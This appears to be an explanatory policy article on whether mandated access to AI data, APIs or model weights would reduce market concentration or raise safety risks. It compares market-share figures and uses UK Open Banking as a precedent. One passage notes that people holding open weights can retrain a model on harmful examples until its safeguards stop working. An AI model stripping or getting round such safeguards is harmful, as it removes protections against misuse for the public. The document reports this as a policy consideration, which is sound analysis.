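# Would mandated data and model access reduce AI concentration or raise safety risks?

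## What is an access mandate, and what could it cover in AI?

An access mandate is a legal duty on a firm to let others use its data, service or technology. Governments have placed such duties on telephone companies and on banks (through Open Banking), and orders from 2025 and 2026 require Google to share search data with competitors, including AI companies. The reasoning is much the same in each industry. A few firms hold most of the market and newcomers lack something that only those firms have, so the state makes the firms supply it. AI is an obvious candidate for an access mandate because a handful of developers build the most capable models and many other businesses run their products on them.

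Supporters expect mandates to help rivals enter the market. Mayer-Schoenberger argues in *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025) that innovation could stall in the AI age unless the law compels access to data. Others expect forced sharing to give more people access to dangerous capabilities, and they point to what already happens when developers publish models voluntarily. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that published models may carry more risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial stake in this argument.

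An access mandate could both reduce AI concentration and raise safety risks. In a policy brief on making market leaders share user data, Biancotti and Ciocca predict that sharing would increase competition but warn that it could worsen risks to privacy and collective security. The balance between these effects depends heavily on what the law requires firms to share.

### Four forms of access

Data portability, a customer's right to have their own data sent to another provider, is the access mandate that transfers the least data. Someone who has used one chatbot for two years could have their conversation history sent to a competing chatbot, which would then start with some knowledge of their work and habits. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has already led the large platforms that the EU designates as "gatekeepers" to offer portability tools. However,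 *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes portability as largely a formality where formats do not match or the transfer costs too much.

Under bulk data sharing, a firm gives rivals a pooled dataset about many users, without each user requesting it. The recipient can see patterns across millions of people that no single customer's data would reveal, such as which result they click after typing an ambiguous query. Because nobody asks the users for permission, the data has to be anonymised to protect them. The recipient still has to train a model on the data and build its own product.

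An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or a service from another. A company with API access to an AI model sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers, but doesn't receive the model itself. Thousands of startups already buy this access. A mandate would limit the developer's freedom to refuse customers or serve them badly. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) makes the fullest proposal, which would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality of service.

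Ramzanali and Rajan object to a provider's power to cut off access, and they have a particular case in mind. In 2025, after press reports that OpenAI would buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some of the Claude models its product ran on. From a safety point of view, that power is the main attraction of an API. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists what a provider can do while the model stays on its servers: track users, watch for risky behaviour and cap the number of requests.

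Of the things a mandate could cover, a copy of the model weights gives the recipient the most access. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who holds a copy can run and alter the model. A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a release can't be reversed. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. They can also retrain the model on harmful examples until its safeguards stop working.

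A mandate could require a developer to license a copy of its model weights to a few named rivals rather than publish them. The licence could require the rivals to delete their copies on demand, but the developer would have no way to cut off access itself. It would depend on the contract and on each rival's security against theft.

| Form of access | Who consents | Can the provider withdraw access? | Does the provider still see the use? | What can the recipient build? |
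|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portability of one customer's data | The customer | No; the customer can stop future transfers, but the recipient may keep earlier data | No | A better service for that customer |
| Bulk data sharing | A regulator or court, in place of the users and the provider | Future deliveries only, and only if the mandate allows it | Only through audits of the recipient | A better rival product, or a model trained on the data |
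| API access | The provider, or the law in its place | Yes, at once, unless the mandate forbids it | Yes, request by request | Applications on top of the model; a rival model only by distillation |
| A copy of the weights | The provider, or the law in its place | Not reliably, and never after public release | No | Anything the model can do, including versions without safeguards |

The forms of access differ in how much they transfer and in the kind of harm they risk. Portability and bulk sharing mainly endanger privacy. API access and weights give recipients a model's capabilities, so the main fear is misuse. An API provides most of those capabilities immediately, but the provider can later revoke access. Bulk data doesn't provide such capabilities by itself, but the provider can't recover it once it has been shared.

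API access is vulnerable to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A customer who sends enough questions and keeps the answers can teach a second model to imitate the first, and the provider has no control over the imitation. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit customers from building competing models this way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect it. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. The drafters of an API mandate would therefore have to decide whether providers can keep those prohibitions. If they can, the mandate would help companies that build applications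 but do little for companies that want to build models.

The price of access matters as much as the right to it, so many mandates include FRAND terms, which require prices and conditions to be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. Under the European Commission's draft measures for Google's search data, for example, Google could charge the extra cost of supplying the data plus a reasonable return, according to Particle.news' *EU Proposes Forcing Google To Share Search Data With Rivals*. The rule in *AI Neutrality* is looser. It restricts differences in how a provider treats its customers, so a provider that charged everyone the same high price would probably comply.

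### Data feedback loops, misuse, proliferation and marginal risk

Much of the competition case for access mandates rests on a feedback loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Mayer-Schoenberger gives the example of Google's spellchecker, which Google trained some twenty years ago on its users' typing errors, when no competitor had a comparable supply. Bulk sharing would interrupt the loop by giving a rival the data before it has the users. Portability would do much less because each customer has to take the trouble to move their own data. Mayer-Schoenberger argues that policies of individual control over data routinely fail to reduce concentration because few of the many people who care about the issue act on it.

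A spellchecker is a favourable example, though, because every typo and its correction can serve directly as training data, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows from text that its users did not write. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes how users' rankings of a model's answers help it to give better ones. But the paper also holds that the right kind of data generally matters more than volume, and that artificially generated data may fill some of the gaps. If so, the barrier to entry that a data-sharing mandate would address is lower than it looks.

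Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can refuse the request, spot a pattern of similar requests and close the account. If the fraudster has the model's weights and runs it independently, there is no account for the provider to close.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, beyond the developer's power to withdraw it, whether or not anyone misuses it. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, nearly matched the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). If a model like that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, everyone who had downloaded it would already have that capability, and a fix from the developer would reach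 only those who chose to install it.

Marginal risk is the risk that access adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June 2026, when an export-control order restricted two of its models. The company objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as The Next Web reported. (It also switched both models off worldwide, which it could do only because customers reached them through its servers.)

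The marginal risk of open models varies with the type of misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) judged it to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for faked intimate images. The judgment about software is now dated, since by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite AI agents that had found previously unknown security flaws. They also warn that assessing marginal risk one release at a time can mislead, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

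The same test applies to the benefits. A law that forced a developer to release weights no better than those already free to download would add little danger, but it would also give rivals little that they lacked. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. Most of what compulsory release could add, to both competition and danger, would come from capabilities that open models do not yet have.

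### Who wants mandates for AI, and who does not

The chief advocates of mandated API access are Ramzanali, Rajan and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who wrote *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) with Ramzanali. Mayer-Schoenberger advocates mandated access to data, and Wheeler also calls for portability and shared access to data in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, however, warns that data-sharing mandates "could do more harm than good". In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google calls the EU's plan for Google's search data an overreach with "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". In its 2026 review of the DMA, the European Commission left generative AI services off the list of services the law covers, Tech Policy Press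 reported.

The most prominent argument of 2026 was about whether developers should remain free to publish model weights, not whether they should be required to. In an open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a large group of technology companies urged the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen competition. The companies conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

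Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspect that safety scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Much of the evidence about what open weights do comes from this dispute, but the dispute is not about whether companies should be compelled to provide access.

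### Access for rivals and access for auditors

Safety researchers and auditors also ask for access to AI models to find out whether the models are dangerous, and some need more access than any competitor would. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators and ties them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Black-box access comes with minimal information about the model and may be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access comes with substantial information and suits a model with a significant jump in capability. White-box access, the deepest level, comes with comprehensive information.

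A developer can give different groups different kinds of access at the same time. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) uses the example of a company that gives a government safety institute access to the weights, lets trusted researchers adapt the model through an API, and offers the public a chat window. The institute gets the most access, but it is a single body with no product to sell. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a general rule that access should become narrower and more conditional as systems become more capable and potentially harmful. Under this rule, the public could not download frontier weights, but vetted organisations would get structured access.

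Unlike a mandate for auditors, a mandate for competitors has to give many firms lasting access and let them sell what they make, since nobody builds a business on access that ends when the test is over. A legislature could therefore give auditors full access to models and still refuse competitors the weights. It could also give auditors access first. Bengio and colleagues include full auditor access before release among the safeguards for open-weight models. At that stage, the developer can still decide to keep the weights.

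## Where is AI concentrated, and is access what holds rivals back?

Selling an AI service takes chips, cloud computing, data, a model and a way to reach users. Concentration varies a great deal between these layers.

### Market shares from chips to users

Chips are probably the most concentrated layer. In February 2024, Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors on which most developers train and run large models (cited in Korinek and Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024). That estimate is old, and it excludes chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. Several companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment are also near-monopolists.

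Cloud computing has more competitors. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon has 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). No other company has more than 4%, but two AI developers have joined the top ten: SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI this year, has 3% and Anthropic has 2%. These figures cover every kind of cloud infrastructure, so concentration in the part that AI developers use may be higher or lower.

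Training data has no comparable market shares, because developers collect much of it without buying it. Some firms have a private supply. Google trains on material from YouTube, Meta on material from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X. The free supply has shrunk. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training.

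At the model layer, three developers take most of the money. By September 2026 businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using AI, up from $33 billion twelve months earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of it, up from 50% the year before. Anthropic took 55% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Open-weight models handled 19% of usage but received 4% of spending. The main reason is price, as 岳 (2026) explains in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese business daily's account of the Menlo findings. A million tokens (the fragments of text that developers bill by) cost an average of $0.13 from an open-weight model and about $0.70 from a closed one.

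Investors disagree about who leads. Menlo's figures come from a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz polled 100 executives at large companies and found that OpenAI had about 56% of those companies' spending on models (*Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and The Decoder notes that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey ranks a company it has invested in first. The surveys also differ in sample and date, which could account for much of the gap. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* gives Menlo's ranking some support. It reports that Anthropic earned more from tokens in July 2026 than any competitor, despite charging more.

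Among consumers, OpenAI is well ahead on most measures. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September 2026, or about 81% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). ChatGPT also accounted for 95% of the visits that AI assistants sent to websites in August (Loupia, *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites*, 2026). Google's Gemini accounted for less than 3%, even though Google claims it has a billion monthly users. Yet Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports a June count in which ChatGPT had less than half the market.

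### How the HHI changes with the market

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For business spending on model APIs, the market shares Menlo reports give an HHI of at least 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067. The remaining 5% of the market can add at most 25 points, even if one firm holds all of it. A year earlier, the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, for an HHI of at least 2,770. The market therefore became much more concentrated during a year of very rapid growth.

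The table repeats the calculation for other markets. The lower figure in each range includes only the listed shares, and the higher one adds the rest of the market as if a single firm held it. The cloud figure is a single estimate because most of the remaining firms have about 1% each.

| Market | Shares used | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT 81% | 6,561–6,922 |
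| Chatbots by brand, December 2025 (*Is Data Really A Barrier to Entry?*) | ChatGPT 61.3%, Gemini 14.6%, Microsoft Copilot 12.6% | 4,130–4,262 |
| The same chatbots, with ChatGPT and Copilot combined | ChatGPT and Copilot 73.9%, Gemini 14.6% | 5,674–5,807 |
| Business API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067–4,092 |
| Business API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770–2,914 |
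| Large companies' model spending, as their executives expected it for 2026 (The Decoder) | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,457–3,578 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, six others with 2–4% each | About 1,360 |

Every version of the chatbot and model markets in the table has an HHI far above 1,800, but the leader differs between versions. A regulator looking at consumer chatbots would place a mandate on OpenAI, while one looking at paid API use might start with Anthropic. Combining ChatGPT and Copilot, both built on OpenAI's GPT models, raises the HHI by about 1,500 points. The two brands compete for users, but a fault or price rise in the underlying model could affect both.

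Other market boundaries are just as hard to settle. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* describes an almost complete duopoly, but it covers only startups, which excludes Google. If chatbots compete with search engines, the market is wider and OpenAI's share of it is smaller. That wider market is difficult to measure, though. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes how an updated report on AI use dropped its comparison with search engines as unreliable.

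### Why the market might tip to one firm

Korinek and Vipra trace the pressure towards concentration to developers' costs. Training a foundation model, a large model that companies adapt to many tasks, is a fixed cost that doesn't rise with the number of customers. Adapting the model to a particular field adds a smaller fixed cost, and answering each additional question costs comparatively little. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is $130 per customer with a million customers and $1.30 with 100 million, so the larger developer can charge less or invest more in its next model.

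These are economies of scale. Foundation models also have economies of scope, which means one model can serve many markets. A developer that has paid to train a model for editing text can sell the same model for checking code or planning holidays.

Spending on computing for frontier models, a fixed cost, roughly tripled every year over the 15 years that Korinek and Vipra examine. If that pace continued, the equivalent of Gemini Ultra's training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. 岳 cites Menlo's estimate that industry-wide spending on model development is running at an annual rate of $102.5 billion.

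When fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. Suppose customers pay AI developers $100 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and keeping up with the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. The market can then support five developers. If that cost doubles and the market doesn't grow, it can support only two.

Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, but they were unsure whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Business spending on AI has since grown more than fivefold in a year, faster than their trend for training costs. The three largest developers increased their share, even though that growth alone should have made room for more developers. Menlo partner Deedy Das says this is because the most capable models attract the great majority of the money.

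A market tips when the leader's advantage starts to reinforce itself and competitors drop out. Korinek and Vipra cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of entry and heavy losses ended with one or a few dominant firms. They find some of the same forces in AI. Users are slow to switch, and a feedback loop between users and data helps improve the models, although it isn't the main source of improvement. Network effects are weaker than on a social network because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins.

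AI also has a push toward concentration that the platforms lacked, because a developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and speed up research on its successor. If further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the leader could keep extending its lead.

No single company dominated the AI market when Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024. Sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's in a head-to-head comparison. The API market appears to be consolidating in 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI together taking 86% of spending, up from 67% a year earlier. But both companies gained share, so there is little sign yet of a single winner.

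### What market power would cost AI's customers

Concentration matters to the rest of the economy if it keeps prices high. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that every business pays before it can use any. For an API, these are roughly a price per token and a subscription or minimum commitment.

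The model compares the country's real income with AI (W<sub>AI</sub>) to its real income without it (W<sub>0</sub>):

$$\frac{W_{AI}}{W_0}=\left(\frac{m_0}{m_{AI}}\right)^{\alpha}\times\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}\times\frac{Y_{AI}}{Y_0}$$

The first term covers production costs, where m is the cost of producing one more unit in the industry that adopts AI and α is the share of household spending that goes to that industry. A high usage fee raises m<sub>AI</sub> and cancels some of the saving. The second term covers variety, where F is the ordinary fixed cost of setting up a business, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between different businesses' products. The third term compares national income, Y, which falls when AI fees go abroad.

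If an access fee equals the ordinary fixed cost, a new business has to cover twice as much before it makes a profit, and the industry supports half as many businesses at the same national income. With α at 0.3 and σ at 4, the second term falls from 1 to about 0.93, so consumers lose about 7% of their real income through reduced variety, not counting the money that leaves the country.

Workers can lose twice, an outcome Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". When AI is cheap, businesses adopt it and displaced workers crowd into other jobs, where their wages fall. If the price of AI then rises slightly, businesses don't rehire the workers, because AI is still cheaper than going back to their old technology. The workers pay more for the industry's products and get nothing in return. An AI monopolist can keep raising its fees until businesses would prefer the old technology.

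If a regulator caps only one fee, the monopolist can raise the other. An API mandate whose FRAND terms fixed the price per token but ignored subscriptions and minimum commitments could therefore leave customers no better off.

The model's main weakness as a guide to 2026 is its assumption of a single supplier. Businesses can choose among several closed models, and the average price of open-weight models fell by about two-thirds in a year. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models and fast followers could restrain prices. They also warn that limiting an AI developer's profits too aggressively could weaken its incentive to innovate.

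### Is data the barrier?

Abbott and Marar oppose compulsory data sharing in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a policy meant to remove it would. By that standard, the price of training data is an ordinary capital cost. Newcomers can scrape the web, license copyrighted works or buy from data brokers, and they can raise money from investors to pay for the data. Abbott and Marar add that a market with few firms may be efficient if large firms have lower costs.

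Google's record in 2026 is good evidence that user data does not decide this market. Google owns the dominant search engine and YouTube, yet its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. The two companies that overtook it had no search engine or social network when they started.

Abbott and Marar's own evidence on market shares is weaker. They report that ChatGPT and Copilot's combined share of the chatbot market fell from 74.7% to 73.9% in the last three months of 2025, a change too small to show much about competition. The later session count suggests greater concentration, though it covers a different set of products.

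A new company can build a strong model quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked in the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete at the frontier. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, now lead the open-weight market. Moonshot's Kimi models account for 61% of businesses' spending on open-weight models, and DeepSeek's models account for 15%.

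Few entrants have turned good models into a large share of revenue. Open-weight models receive only 4% of model spending, with about 2.4% going to Kimi and 0.6% to DeepSeek. xAI isn't among the three leaders in Menlo's API figures, so its share is at most 5%. Low prices partly explain these small shares, and customers' reluctance to switch suppliers might too. These companies already have capable models but lack paying customers, and more training data might not bring them any.

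Abbott and Marar's argument is weaker on capital. They rely on the principle that capital requirements are no barrier where capital markets work efficiently and uncertainty is low, but future AI profits are very uncertain. As examples of successful fundraising, they cite five independent developers that had raised about $7 billion in total by March 2024, $5 billion of it for Anthropic. At the 2026 rate, the industry spends that much on developing models in under four weeks.

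Much of the available money also comes from companies that already dominate another layer. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors in the French developer Mistral, and Alibaba and Tencent among those in Moonshot. Such deals can give the investor leverage. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models.

Abbott and Marar are therefore persuasive that general training data isn't what keeps most rivals out, but less persuasive that rivals face no barriers at all. Like Korinek and Vipra, they accept that large developers have lower costs, and the two pairs differ mainly over whether customers will benefit. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, customers benefit fully only if the savings reach them as lower prices, and a monopolist has little reason to pass the savings on.

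### Which bottlenecks a mandate could relieve

Access mandates work best on things that a firm can share and still use, such as data and trained models. If Google gives a rival a copy of a dataset or a model's weights, Google still has the original. Computing capacity is different, because when one developer uses an hour of a chip's time, no other developer can use that hour.

Data access could help a developer that needs specific data held by one firm, such as records of what people search for and click on. Korinek and Vipra recommend it where feedback loops are strong, and suggest alternatives where privacy law restricts it. One is to stop a large company from using data it collected for one service to train models for another. This would narrow the company's advantage without giving anyone's records to a rival.

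API access could relieve the bottleneck for businesses that build applications. In 2023 OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. A non-discrimination rule would address that directly. It could also slow the growth of the advantage that model developers gain from using their own best models in research, if outsiders got access to those models soon enough. Rivals would still depend on the supplier and on the total price it charged.

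Compulsory access to weights would spare the recipient the cost of training, but not the rising cost of the chips that run the model. On OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to hundreds of models, 80% of all tokens now come from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agent traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February 2026. A company with free weights but little computing capacity couldn't serve many of these agents.

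Mandated access would only partly reduce the advantage that incumbents get from distribution. Portability and common API standards would make switching easier, but they wouldn't remove Google's AI features from Gmail or Microsoft's from Office. Distribution may be less of an obstacle in business sales than it looks. Using spending data from the payments company Ramp, Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. A rival with a good enough model could grow quickly by winning over a modest number of these heavy spenders.

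Mandating access to data, APIs or weights would not create more chips or finance a data centre. It would also do little to help rivals attract talent, because Korinek and Vipra find that researchers tend to prefer employers with plenty of computing power. A government could protect smaller developers from unfair treatment by forbidding cloud companies to discriminate between AI developers or demand exclusive contracts. Smaller developers would still have to pay for computing capacity, and in a shortage some developers would not get the capacity they need.

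## How does Open Banking work, and how many people use it?

Open Banking requires banks to let customers share their account data with other companies. This is a form of data portability, but the data can keep flowing after the first transfer. Banks must also let customers use these companies to start payments from their accounts.

### The UK order and the EU directive

The UK scheme began as a remedy for weak competition between banks. According to Open Banking Limited, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported in 2016 that established banks didn't have to compete hard for customers and that newer banks struggled to grow. Only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. The CMA hoped that if customers could easily share their account history, other companies would use it to find them a cheaper account or loan.

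The CMA's order of February 2017 covered the nine largest providers of current accounts in Great Britain and Northern Ireland, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. They had to publish details of their products and make customers' current-account data available through a common set of APIs. They also had to pay for a new body, now called Open Banking Limited (OBL), to write the technical standard.

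The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) dealt with a different problem, called screen scraping. Companies such as Germany's Sofort were already making payments for customers by logging in to their bank accounts with their passwords. This let the companies see everything the customer could see, and no payments regulator supervised them. PSD2 brought them under supervision and gave them a right of access in return. From January 2018, every bank in the EU that offered online payment accounts had to let authorised companies read account data and initiate payments with the customer's consent.

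PSD2 applied to far more banks than the CMA's order did, but it didn't prescribe a single API standard, and several competing standards developed across Europe. The UK applied both from the same day and kept its version of PSD2 after leaving the EU.

### How one request works

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to read her current account. In the UK the request goes through six steps.

1. **Consent.** The app tells her which data it wants, why, and for how long. She agrees in the app.
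2. **Identification.** The app presents a digital certificate to her bank and sends the list of permissions she has agreed to. The bank can check the app's operator against a directory of authorised companies that OBL maintains.
3. **Authentication.** The app redirects her to her own bank's app or website, where she logs in as usual, often with a fingerprint on a phone that the bank recognises. She chooses which accounts to share. The budgeting app never sees her password.
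4. **Token.** The bank sends her back to the app with a single-use code. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that works only for the permissions she gave.
5. **API call.** The app sends the token with a request, such as one for her recent transactions. The bank checks the token and returns the data in a standard format. The app can repeat this up to four times a day without her being present.
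6. **Expiry and withdrawal.** Every 90 days the app must ask her to confirm that she still consents. She can also withdraw consent at any time, in the app or through her bank, and the bank then stops honouring the token. The app may still hold data that it has already copied, subject to data protection law.

The last step was harder until 2022 because customers had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep the connection, and apps lost many users this way. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, then moved the check to the app. The EU kept the login at the bank but lengthened the interval to 180 days.

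A payment works in much the same way, except that the customer approves a particular payee and amount, and the permission can be used only once. A variable recurring payment allows repeated transfers. The customer agrees in advance how much the company can take in each period and when the permission ends, as Open Banking Limited explains. The version that the nine banks must offer without charge is for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts, such as from a current account to savings.

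### Who gets access, and who pays

A company needs authorisation or registration from the FCA before it can request data. The FCA examines its security, management and insurance, and the company needs more capital if it wants to initiate payments. In August 2026, Open Banking Limited listed 238 third-party providers, but only 140 regulated companies of any kind, including banks, had a product live with customers. Smaller companies can avoid the full process by working as agents of an authorised one. Open Banking Limited counted 406 such agents in March 2025.

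A bank must give authorised companies the access that the law requires without demanding a contract or charging for it, and it can refuse only for good reason, such as evidence of fraud. The nine banks also fund OBL. Third-party companies usually earn their money from businesses, such as shops that pay to receive payments or lenders that pay for reports on applicants' income.

The banks therefore carry most of the cost and receive little of the revenue. Two consultancies working for the FCA found that many banks lack a direct financial incentive and treat the scheme as a compliance obligation, according to *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025). Banks and payment companies have since developed commercial variable recurring payments for things like household bills. Banks can charge for these because they go beyond the mandate.

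### UK uptake from 2018 to 2026

Open Banking Limited (OBL) announced in July 2026 that customers had made more than a billion Open Banking payments through the nine banks. Almost all of them came after 2020. The table gives figures from OBL and its predecessor, the Open Banking Implementation Entity. The payment totals for 2021 and 2022 are from *UK sees growth in Open Banking payments in 2022* (Duncan, 2023), and those for 2024 and 2025 are from *Open banking in 2025 now part of the UK's everyday financial life* (Joachim).

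| Year | Payments | Users or connections near the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 320,000 | No figure |
| 2019 | No figure | 1 million (January 2020) |
| 2020 | More than 4 million | 2.8 million |
| 2021 | 25.2 million | 4.5 million (January 2022) |
| 2022 | 68.2 million | More than 7 million (March 2023) |
| 2023 | 11.4 million in July alone | No figure |
| 2024 | About 224 million (from the 57% growth reported for 2025) | 12.1 million |
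| 2025 | 351 million | 16.5 million |
| 2026 | 40.2 million in June alone | 18.8 million (June) |

Open Banking Limited's *UK open banking marks fourth year milestone with over 4 million users* (2022) gives a running total of 26.6 million payments by the end of 2021. This is less than the sum of the 2020 and 2021 figures, but the discrepancy is too small to alter the trend.

Payment growth is slowing in percentage terms. Payments were 67% higher in March 2025 than a year earlier, according to Open Banking Limited's *Adoption analysis*, but about 46% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. The number of connections fell by 4.2% in June 2026, although one month is weak evidence of a trend.

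Most of the early users wanted data. Small businesses, in particular, connected their bank accounts to online accounting software so they no longer had to type in transactions. Open Banking Limited's *Impact Report 4 sees significant growth in open banking payments* (2023) records that 16% of small businesses and 11% of consumers used Open Banking in March 2023. Use of data services levelled off in 2022 and 2023, and Money Dashboard, a well-known budgeting app, closed in October 2023.

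Payments overtook data sharing in the middle of 2023. The tax authority, HMRC, had given many people a reason to try Open Banking payments. Taxpayers made 1.3 million of them to HMRC in January 2025, worth £4.7 billion, but by then these were only about 5% of all Open Banking payments that month. Airlines, food delivery companies and gambling sites were offering them too. In March 2025, Open Banking accounted for about 8% of the transfers made through Faster Payments, the UK's instant bank-transfer system. That figure includes OBL's estimate for banks outside the nine.

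Data requests still far outnumber payments because apps make them automatically. The nine banks handled 2.92 billion successful API calls in September 2026, according to Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*. That is more than twice as many as all of Open Banking handled in 2019. About 79% of the September calls were for account data. In June there were roughly 150 calls for every connection, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how many people find the service useful.

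### What counts as a user

OBL counts someone as an active user in a given month if they made at least one Open Banking payment or had a data connection that was in use. The second condition is easy to meet. Apple Wallet has been able to show UK customers their bank balance through Open Banking since September 2023, and a customer who set this up once could count as active without thinking about it again.

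Open Banking Limited (OBL), whose job includes both promoting Open Banking and measuring its use, can't tell when the same person uses it with two banks, so it counts that person as two connections. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* points out that OBL has called these connections "users". In September 2025, for instance, OBL announced that 15.16 million people and businesses were using the technology, "nearly one in three" adults, and explained in a footnote that the figure counted connections.

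The UK has about 55 million adults, so if every connection in June 2026 had belonged to a different adult, 34% of adults would have been using Open Banking. The true share of adults using it through the nine banks must be lower, since some people have several connections and some connections belong to businesses. But the count excludes people who use Open Banking only with other banks, such as Monzo or Starling.

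OBL's own estimate of penetration is lower. It put 13.3 million active users in March 2025 at 18.4% of the people and small businesses with online access to a current account. That implies a base of 72 million, more than the UK population, so it must also include many people more than once. Connections have since grown by about 41%. If the base hasn't changed, penetration was about 26% in June 2026. A quarter of adults is probably a better estimate than a third.

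### Australia, Brazil and the United States

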